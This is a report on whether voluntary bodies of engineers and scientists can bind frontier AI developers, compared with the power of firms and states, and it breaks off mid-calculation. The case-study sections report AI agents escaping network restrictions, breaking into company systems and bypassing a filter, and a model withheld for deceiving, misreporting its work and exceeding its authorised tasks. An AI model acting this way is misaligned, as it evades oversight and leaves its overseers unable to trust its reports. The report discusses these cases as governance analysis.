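# The power and authority of voluntary technologist bodies in governing frontier AI

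## What is a voluntary technologist body, and what would make its decisions binding?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of developing them. The boundary moves with every new generation of models, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have had to choose one. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the European Commission can add others on other grounds, such as their number of users. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats that legal category as equivalent to frontier AI.

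A voluntary technologist body is a group of engineers, scientists or technology companies that sets rules or gives judgments. No law requires anyone to join or obey it. A small number of companies build frontier AI models, and many engineers and scientists inside and outside those companies want a say in how the work goes and have organised to get it.

Private rule-makers also exist outside AI, and some are very influential. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied three non-governmental organisations of this kind for their book *New Global Rulers*, which they summarise in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). The International Accounting Standards Board writes rules for company accounts in more than a hundred countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission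 together account for 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods.

### Power, authority and binding rules

Suppose a body of engineers examines a new model and tells its developer not to release it. The developer has spent heavily on the model, and rivals are close behind. Does the developer comply?

The developer may hold the model back because releasing it would now drive away customers, lead key staff to resign, or hurt the developer in some other way. In that case the body has power, meaning that it can change what a developer does, whether or not anyone accepts its right to do so.

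The developer may instead hold the model back because it accepts that the decision belongs to the body. In that case the body has authority, an accepted right to decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, supplies a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives that are reasons to act, and on most accounts they are reasons because of who issued them, whatever their content. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that such a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. His account suggests a test. The engineers have practical authority if the developer delays the launch even though it thinks their analysis is wrong and expects no penalty for ignoring them. If it delays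 because it reruns the analysis and agrees, they have persuaded it.

Authority is rarely enough on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a state most citizens regard as rightful needs the power to compel those who will not go along. This report therefore calls a rule binding if a developer would lose more than it gained by ignoring the rule or by resigning from the body to escape it.

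For a developer that looks only at money, a rule binds when p × C is greater than G, where G is the developer's gain from breaking the rule, C is the cost imposed on it if the breach is discovered, and p is the probability that the breach is discovered and the cost is imposed. Suppose an early release is worth €500 million and the penalty is €1 billion. At a 30 percent chance of paying the penalty, the expected cost is €300 million, so the developer releases early. At 60 percent, the same penalty has an expected cost of €600 million, so the developer waits.

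This definition does not mention law. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, a study of private schemes on labour and the environment, call a norm voluntary when the law does not require it. They add that pressure from campaigners, customers' demands and trade-association rules often make such norms mandatory in practice. Jessica Green, a political scientist who studies private environmental rules, reports in The Regulatory Review that Walmart, for example, has sustainability standards for more than two hundred products, and that suppliers must meet them or lose Walmart as a customer. Few private bodies have such leverage. Abbott and Snidal judge market and public pressure to be weaker and less certain than state action.

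How much force a rule needs also depends on the problem it addresses. Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems, in which the incentive to join grows with the number of others who have joined, from prisoner's dilemmas, in which it does not. A maker of electrical plugs gains little by departing from the common socket (G is close to zero), so the standard hardly needs enforcing. An instruction not to release a model needs more enforcement if a rival would take the customers. Every developer might prefer that all of them hold back, but each would still do better by releasing its model while the others held back.

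### Five kinds of body

Technologists' bodies differ in who belongs to them and in what they can do once they have reached a judgment.

- An open standards group, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), can publish a specification for anyone who wants to use it. Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, disclaims any attempt to mandate a standard's use or to police it.
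- A professional society, such as the IEEE for electrical and electronics engineers or the ACM for computing, can publish a code of ethics and expel a member who breaks it. It has no such hold over the member's employer.
- A company consortium, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers themselves, can agree common safety practices and pass information between competitors.
- An independent evaluator, such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, can test a model to which it has access and report what it found.
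- Scientists or company staff acting together, through open letters or through meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, can make a warning public. Staff can also refuse to do the work.

Open standards groups and collective action by scientists or staff are decentralised, meaning that no central office can commit the participants. The IETF has no membership. Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list, and participants act as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. An AI company's engineer who agrees to a text there does not commit the company to it, and neither does a researcher who signs a letter.

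Societies, consortia and evaluators have central offices with different powers. A society's office can discipline individuals. A consortium's office can hold companies to the terms they accepted on joining, but only while they remain members. An evaluator's office can direct only its own staff. A body without a central office is hard to buy or shut down, but nobody in it can assure a government or a competing developer that the participants will comply.

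### Consent, delegation and expertise

The plainest way for a voluntary body to gain an accepted right to say no to a developer is through the developer's consent. A developer that joins and promises to follow the body's decisions takes on an obligation to do so, but only as far as it promised. For example, a company that agreed to share accident reports has not agreed to let the body veto its products.

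If a body's decisions bind members only because leaving would harm them, it is also unclear whether those members consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's example of a man carried onto a ship against his will. He obeys the captain because the alternative is a stormy sea, so his staying on board does not show that he consents. A developer is in a similar position if it stays in a body only to avoid being ruined by leaving. The encyclopedia also gives the reply that people often make commitments to avoid a terrible outcome, as when they buy health insurance, and that those commitments still seem to bind them. For an AI body, this reply is most convincing if the developer accepted the consequences of leaving while it was still free not to join.

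The second source is a grant from a state, which Green calls delegated private authority. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, states delegated the monitoring of carbon-offset projects to private agents. Green contrasts this with entrepreneurial authority, in which private actors write rules first and then win adopters through pressure, persuasion or material benefits. One example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard for company emissions that two non-governmental organisations created while states were still arguing over emissions trading.

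States keep control over the agents they delegate to. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, Green found that states enlisted private actors to a limited extent and controlled them carefully. The authority of international bodies is similarly limited by the purposes and terms of their founding treaties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority*.

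Technologists have plenty of expertise, but expertise alone only qualifies them to give advice. The political philosopher Estlund (2009) observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that patients defer to a doctor's knowledge, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to argue from "I know what should be done" to "I should be in charge."

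Estlund grants that some people know better than others, but argues that other reasonable people may doubt who those people are, and that a right to rule needs a justification they could accept. Daniel Viehoff makes a related argument in *Authority and Expertise*. In a society with many outlooks, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains general authority over them all. Both arguments concern the government of citizens, but the same difficulty arises with AI companies, because a developer's own safety researchers may interpret the same test results differently from a voluntary body's experts.

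Expertise still matters, because it often explains why a company signs up or why a state delegates. In *A Theory of Private Authority*, a chapter of her book, Green argues that expertise is a key source of legitimacy, and so of consent, because experts can offer benefits that others want. Büthe and Mattli explain much of the delegation to private standard-setters by regulators' own lack of expertise and resources. In the release example, the engineers' knowledge gives the developer a reason to believe that the model is dangerous, while a prior agreement or a statute gives it a reason to stop even if it disagrees.

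### Six conditions for a binding decision

Research on private authority began largely with companies. Haufler, Porter and Cutler (1999), in *Private Authority and International Affairs*, describe firms that set rules "for themselves and for others" where governments are unwilling to intervene. Abbott and Snidal come closest to listing what effective regulation requires. They name its functions (making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions) and four competencies: expertise, operational capacity, independence from the regulated firms, and representativeness. CeSIA sets out a similar list for outside scrutiny of AI developers, which includes access, independence, resources and expertise. The working checklist below combines these ideas and adds a power to stop, and none of these works contains it in this form.

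1. Coverage: does the rule reach developers who did not volunteer? Abbott and Snidal found that private schemes leave large gaps. Several of them target the big clothing brands, two concentrate on university apparel, and industries such as hardware, with no famous label to protect, go largely untouched. The test is to name the capable developer least likely to join and ask whether the rule affects it.

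2. Access to information: can the body see what it judges? Self-regulation tends to be opaque to outsiders, Abbott and Snidal write, and the opacity hurts sincere firms too, since they struggle to prove that they are sincere. The test is whether the body examined the version due for release, before the release, or only read the developer's summary.

3. Power to stop: can the body halt a training run or a release? Abbott and Snidal's functions include no advance veto. Punishment after the fact may do for many factory conditions, which an owner can put right. It does much less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes, because nobody can call back the copies. Here one asks who, apart from the developer's own management, can withhold something that the run or the release needs, such as a licence or computing power.

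4. Sanctions: can the body impose a cost? The cost has to be large enough, and likely enough, to exceed the gain. For scale, CeSIA gives the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act as 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that comes to €600 million. Where the heaviest penalty is expulsion, the question is what membership is worth to the company in money, staff or reputation.

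5. Independence: can the body survive displeasing its funders? Schemes run by firms lack independence from their own targets, in Abbott and Snidal's assessment, and campaign groups may choose policies that attract donors. Cutler and her co-editors ask of private authority in general whether firms are supplying goods that everyone needs or organising to keep governments out of their business. Two facts help to settle it for a given body: the share of income that comes from its largest funder, and what happened to that income after the last unwelcome finding.

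6. Legitimacy: do those governed, and the public, accept the body's right to decide? CeSIA doubts that companies have the standing to make decisions that affect entire populations. The two audiences may also want different things. Abbott and Snidal note that business and non-business groups apply quite different criteria, so that approval from one can cost a body the approval of the other. The hard test is a decision that the losers believe to be mistaken. Estlund's model is the jury trial, whose verdict people have a duty to respect even when it is wrong, partly because the procedure has a visible tendency to get things right.

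Technical procedure does not by itself secure legitimacy. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms, conducted over two hundred interviews, and concluded that rule-making in the three organisations they studied is highly political, though participants conduct it in technical language. American interests tend to prevail in financial rules and European interests in product standards. They attribute this difference to domestic institutions, arguing that companies have more influence when these institutions alert them early to the international agenda and help them present a common position.

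The six conditions are not equally strict. A heavy enough sanction can substitute for a power to stop where the harm is reversible, and a secure veto can make sanctions less important. Neither is much use to a body that cannot examine the model. Some of the conditions also conflict. The people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer, so a body that draws on them gains information but risks its independence. Abbott and Snidal find the same difficulty in every scheme run by a single type of actor: firms know the business but are not independent of it, campaign groups are independent but have little managerial capacity, and states acting across borders are short of information and favour their own national interests. Schemes that combine these actors can supply what each one lacks, but they also bring mutual suspicion and harder bargaining.

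## What power do firms and states have over frontier AI that technologists' bodies lack?

A developer may lose nothing by ignoring a body of engineers, but it cannot so easily ignore the company that rents it computers or the government that licenses its chips. At almost every step, from ordering hardware to serving millions of users, some company or government has the legal right or physical means to halt a frontier model.

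### From chips to release

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. Either company could refuse an order. The US government can block sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, because exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department.

The developer then installs the chips in its own data centres or rents computing time from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A cloud contract normally lets the provider suspend a customer that breaks its terms, which would end a training run at once, but the provider has strong commercial reasons not to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion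 in the eleven months to August 2026.

A developer's managers can stop a training run within hours, because the company owns or leases the machines and employment contracts oblige the staff to follow instructions. An engineer who thinks the run is dangerous can object, refuse to work on it or resign, but the company can give the job to someone else.

A finished training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The developer guards the weights as a trade secret, and a court can order a company to destroy a model. In 2022, for example, a settlement filed in a US federal court required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. Such an order needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, usually comes after the harm, and achieves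 little once the developer has published the weights.

Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. Few outsiders can stop them at this stage, because no customer has a contract for the model yet and product rules mostly apply to products on the market.

A developer can switch off a released model that runs on its own servers. If another company hosts the model, whether the developer can do this depends on the contract between them. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs in October 2026 that OpenAI could pause or withdraw a model it controlled. He added that it did not always control models that others made available.

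A voluntary technologist body does not own the chips, employ the people who train the models or grant licences. It can halt a model only if someone who holds one of these powers has agreed, in a contract or a statute, to use it when the body tells them to.

### OpenAI's decisions to stop

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a UN scientific panel. Over the following months, OpenAI stopped parts of its own work three times.

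On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The pause covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, then went ahead with it.

OpenAI paused some work again in late September. It reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and announced a wider pause in work that gave its most capable models external tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards,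 so the company would both set the standard for resuming and decide when it had been met.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the company's reasons. The press accounts describe no role for a regulator or outside evaluator in the decision.

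Holding back a flagship model costs money, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case of a major developer doing so on safety grounds. The decision may have cost OpenAI less than it appears, though, because the company had other models to offer. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

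Outsiders can check very little of this. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the original report did not identify them. Jain stressed that the model had failed to stay within its authority and to report its work properly. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon told MPs that it "didn't refuse enough". Both explanations may be true, but nobody can assess them without the test results.

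OpenAI can also reverse its own decisions. It restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the August pause, and it could release GPT-6.1 Astra or a successor whenever its managers judge the results good enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no frontier laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop anything.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer on Friday 12 June 2026, only days after launching them. The Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban extended to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House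 forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not readily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic's announcements are the main first-hand record of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic described an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities. Media reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the official who issued it. From this, Just Security infers that the legal basis was "most likely" the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Without the order's text, neither Lutnick's role nor the legal basis is certain.

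If the inference is right, the order used the Commerce Department's power under the act to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The company must stop the activity until it has the licence. The department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to American firms that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. US export law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how the order covered Anthropic's own staff. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily face.

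Just Security considers such letters routine but the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce had not previously placed export controls on the two models, and now no foreign national anywhere could use them. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

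According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. It is unclear why the department singled out Anthropic. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

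The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had examined both models before launch. A member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around their safeguards, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the peer's account is correct, a warning from expert testers did not stop the launch, but an order from a department with licensing power reversed it within days.

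On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, gave no reason for the change.

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. When an order is secret, the public cannot tell whether the facts justified it. The episode is strong evidence that a state can stop a model, but it does little to show that the state can identify which models should be stopped.

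### European enforcement and American chip controls

The European Commission works under published rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. The process can go through several stages:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider (Article 91).
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for the work and request access through the provider's interface or to the source code (Article 92).
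3. The Commission can request measures to bring the provider into compliance or reduce a serious risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses one of these requests, up to the 3 percent of worldwide turnover mentioned earlier (Article 101).

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, without first proving that the model is dangerous. A voluntary evaluator that is refused access can only announce that it did not see the model.

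The Commission still has limited power over a model before it goes on the market. The AI Act does not require official approval before release, and it largely exempts earlier research, testing and development. The Commission therefore has no general power to halt a training run in California. A developer with enough to gain from a breach might pay the fine, unless it also feared losing the European market. Technical standards and a voluntary code of practice provide much of the detail on what compliance means.

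US control over chips applies much earlier. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules can also cover chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make with American technology. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. By July it was telling customers that the government had promised to grant the licences.

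These controls can slow a whole country's AI industry, but they do not distinguish dangerous training runs from harmless ones, and they cannot recover chips that customers already have. They also depend on who is in government. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, a broader set of export controls, because it considered the rule harmful to American innovation.

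### A public body without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023, has state backing but none of these powers. Its budget is roughly eight times that of its US counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI had tested more than 30 models in collaboration with companies by April 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

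No British law requires developers to let AISI test their systems. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The weakness of this arrangement became clear on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had received access.

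Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said this was already policy for every new frontier model. AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either American testers had finished first or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

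The reports describe a request and mention no licence requirement or court order. But both companies knew from the Fable 5 suspension three months earlier what the US government could do if a request failed.

The block was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. Asked how durable the agreement was, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI had regained access through diplomacy but still had no legal claim to it.

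On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. The UK has not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable. It has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no mandatory incident reporting. It cannot restrict or halt deployment. Its controls on training, internal use and containment are insufficient, as are its safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also found liability and redress inadequate and whistleblower protection too weak.

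The committee wants AISI to keep providing technical evidence and a new regulator to give the orders. That regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summary. Ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept. This division fits Estlund's warning that being an expert does not make someone a boss. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for a statutory oversight body in September, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, after finding that regulators could not test models before release or block them.

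The government was still relying on requests at the end of November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### What holds states back

New British powers would not reach every developer. The Commons committee acknowledges that firms based in the US and China build most of the leading models. Parliament could keep a model off the British market, but it could not send inspectors into a Californian laboratory without American cooperation. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that Britain "needs access" to American and Chinese models to regulate properly, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. This dependence gives the government a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies and their home governments.

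Governments also depend on the companies' expertise, but even the companies, with full access, can be slow to recognise danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. An outside inspector who knew the systems less well might have needed longer. Relying on the developer is also risky. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

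Rivalry between states discourages them from using their powers. A country that halts its own developers cannot halt those elsewhere, so it risks losing its lead without reducing the danger. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed international guardrails. That position can change, since his AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but a reporting duty burdens the national industry far less than a halt.

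Firms also have economic leverage over governments. The Commons committee opens with an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it hopes to build an export industry in AI testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies on which they also rely for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. A minister considering a stop order must expect the company to threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere. The committee argues that safeguards help growth, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. That argument may persuade a government to regulate in general, but it is less likely to persuade it to issue an order that would lose it a particular investment next month.

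Law is also slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years later. By comparison, Anthropic launched, withdrew and began restoring Fable 5 in less than a month. Emergency orders are faster but may come with little explanation, as the June order did.

Finally, a regulator may fail to use its strongest power in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers. It never used the most severe one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

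### Control in many hands

*Who Can Say No?* offers an explanation of why many actors can influence frontier AI but few take responsibility for stopping it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to act. The paper argues that different actors now hold the abilities to build, check and stop frontier AI, with no structure connecting them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can examine the systems and warn of problems. Investors can withhold money but have mostly rewarded speed, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

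The events of 2026 support much of this. OpenAI could examine and stop its models, but it answered to no outside supervisor for the decision. AISI could examine some models but could not stop any. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5, but it published no findings that others could check.

Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent centres watch one another, over a single world controller. This prevents one captured or mistaken body from deciding everything. But it also lets each actor assume that another will act, so they ask every organisation to name the person who can say no.

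Their plan starts with publication, which any laboratory can undertake alone. Next, a contract would give an independent supervisor inside the laboratory the authority to halt certain training runs, releases and uses of agents. A law would come last. The paper acknowledges that a laboratory facing a costly stop can escape the contract by withdrawing, restructuring or moving the work to another jurisdiction. Lasting oversight therefore needs licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in statute.

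The proposal is untested, and the paper concedes that the theories behind it do not show that it would work. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The paper's account of the problem is better supported than its proposal, because anyone can trace the powers it describes through ownership, contracts and law.

The table applies the six conditions to firms, states and voluntary bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

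| Condition | AI firms | States | Voluntary technologist bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Their own models; no firm can slow a rival | Developers within their jurisdiction, and some beyond it through chip exports or market access | Those who choose to take part |
| Access to information | The fullest access, though staff can miss or misread warnings | A legal right in the EU; voluntary cooperation in the UK | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
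| Power to stop | Immediate for training, internal use and models they host; lost once they publish the weights | Proven in the US by the Fable 5 order; available in the EU for models on the market; missing in the UK | None, unless a contract or law grants it |
| Sanctions | Discipline and dismissal of their own staff; none over rival developers | Fines, refusal of licences and removal from the market | Public criticism, and expulsion where there is membership |
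| Independence | Weak, since each firm judges its own product | Free of the developer's payroll, but exposed to rivalry, politics and the wish for investment | Varies with funding, membership and reliance on access |
| Legitimacy | A clear right to direct their own staff and property; a disputed right to set risks for the public | Strongest for elected governments acting under published law; weaker for secret orders | Rests on expertise and consent, without a public mandate |

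## Why did internet engineers' standards work without legal force?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has none of the powers that firms and states hold over frontier AI, such as withholding chips, dismissing a company's staff or issuing fines. It tells newcomers that it does not control or even patrol the internet. Yet email, web browsing and video calls depend on protocols (rules for exchanging data) that its volunteers wrote and that equipment makers around the world follow.

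### From draft to standard

A new protocol begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can read and criticise online. It has no official status, and the IETF marks it as expired if nobody changes it for six months. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed replacement for rules that date from 1996, describes this stage and the later ones.

A working group discusses the draft by email and at meetings, and tries to reach rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how this differs from a vote. Suppose most of the group prefers protocol X, but one engineer objects that protocol Y is simpler and cleaner. Others answer that they already have a lot of working code similar to X, and that products using an untested protocol might fail to connect. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered and answered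 the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still disagrees. The engineer can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal.

The group cannot easily vote, because an organisation without members has no list of voters. At meetings the chair sometimes asks each side to hum, which gives a rough idea of support without a count. The decision depends on whether the group has answered the objections. On Resnick's account, a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against still might. A company therefore should not be able to win by sending more staff. Resnick was partly defending an ideal, though, and he complained that more and more IETF decisions looked just like votes.

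When the group has finished, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the IETF's senior technical managers, decides whether to approve the text. The IETF publishes approved texts in a series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Most protocols start as "Proposed Standards", which must be stable and well reviewed but usually don't need a working product. To become a full "Internet Standard", a protocol needs a record of successful use, with several independently written products that work together. This requirement reflects the second half of the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", which comes from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Dave Clark.

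Adoption of IETF standards is left to the market. The label "required" in an IETF document means only that a product must implement the protocol to conform. *Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, 2013) lists voluntary adoption among the principles that the IETF shares with other standards organisations. IETF engineers like to say that they are not the protocol police, a saying that *Establishing the Protocol Police* (Grover, 2021) parodied as an April Fools' joke by announcing such a force.

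### Why vendors comply

Suppose a company sells a router that formats its data differently from everyone else's. Other routers cannot read the data, so customers cannot reach any websites and return the router. Because customers notice the fault at once and the company loses the sale, nobody has to inspect the product or punish the company.

This pressure proved stronger than government support for a rival. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes how the IETF's protocols competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards from the International Organization for Standardization. Many governments backed OSI, and from 1990 to 1995 US federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought new networks. But OSI's designers had planned it before they had much practical experience, and it turned out more complicated than users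 needed. The IETF's protocols prevailed because they already worked.

Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that American railway companies also set their own standards in the nineteenth century, using a body they formed, the General Time Convention, to standardise time zones, track gauges and signalling. They conclude that private governance has handled technical coordination well, but that each industry they examined also needed the state for other purposes.

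### Coordination and restraint in numbers

Two small games show why the IETF's method suits some problems and not others. The payoffs are illustrative, not measured, and rank the outcomes for each company.

In the coordination game, two vendors each choose a protocol. Each gets 3 if the protocols match and 0 if they do not. Each cell lists Vendor A's payoff first.

| | Vendor B uses protocol X | Vendor B uses protocol Y |
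|---|---|---|
| **Vendor A uses protocol X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Vendor A uses protocol Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both vendors use the same protocol, whether X or Y, either one's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it switched alone. The vendors only need a way to settle on the same protocol, and a published standard provides one. They may still argue fiercely before the standard is set. If X were worth 4 to vendor A and only 2 to vendor B, vendor B would fight for Y in the working group. If it lost, it would still use X, because 2 is better than 0.

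In the restraint game, two AI labs each decide whether to hold back a risky model or race ahead with it. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If lab B races, lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Lab A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for lab B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Publishing a standard for holding back doesn't change these payoffs.

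A penalty can change them. If a lab that races has to pay F with probability p, its expected cost is p × F.

- If the other lab holds back, racing yields 5 − pF. Holding back is better when 3 > 5 − pF, so pF must exceed 2.
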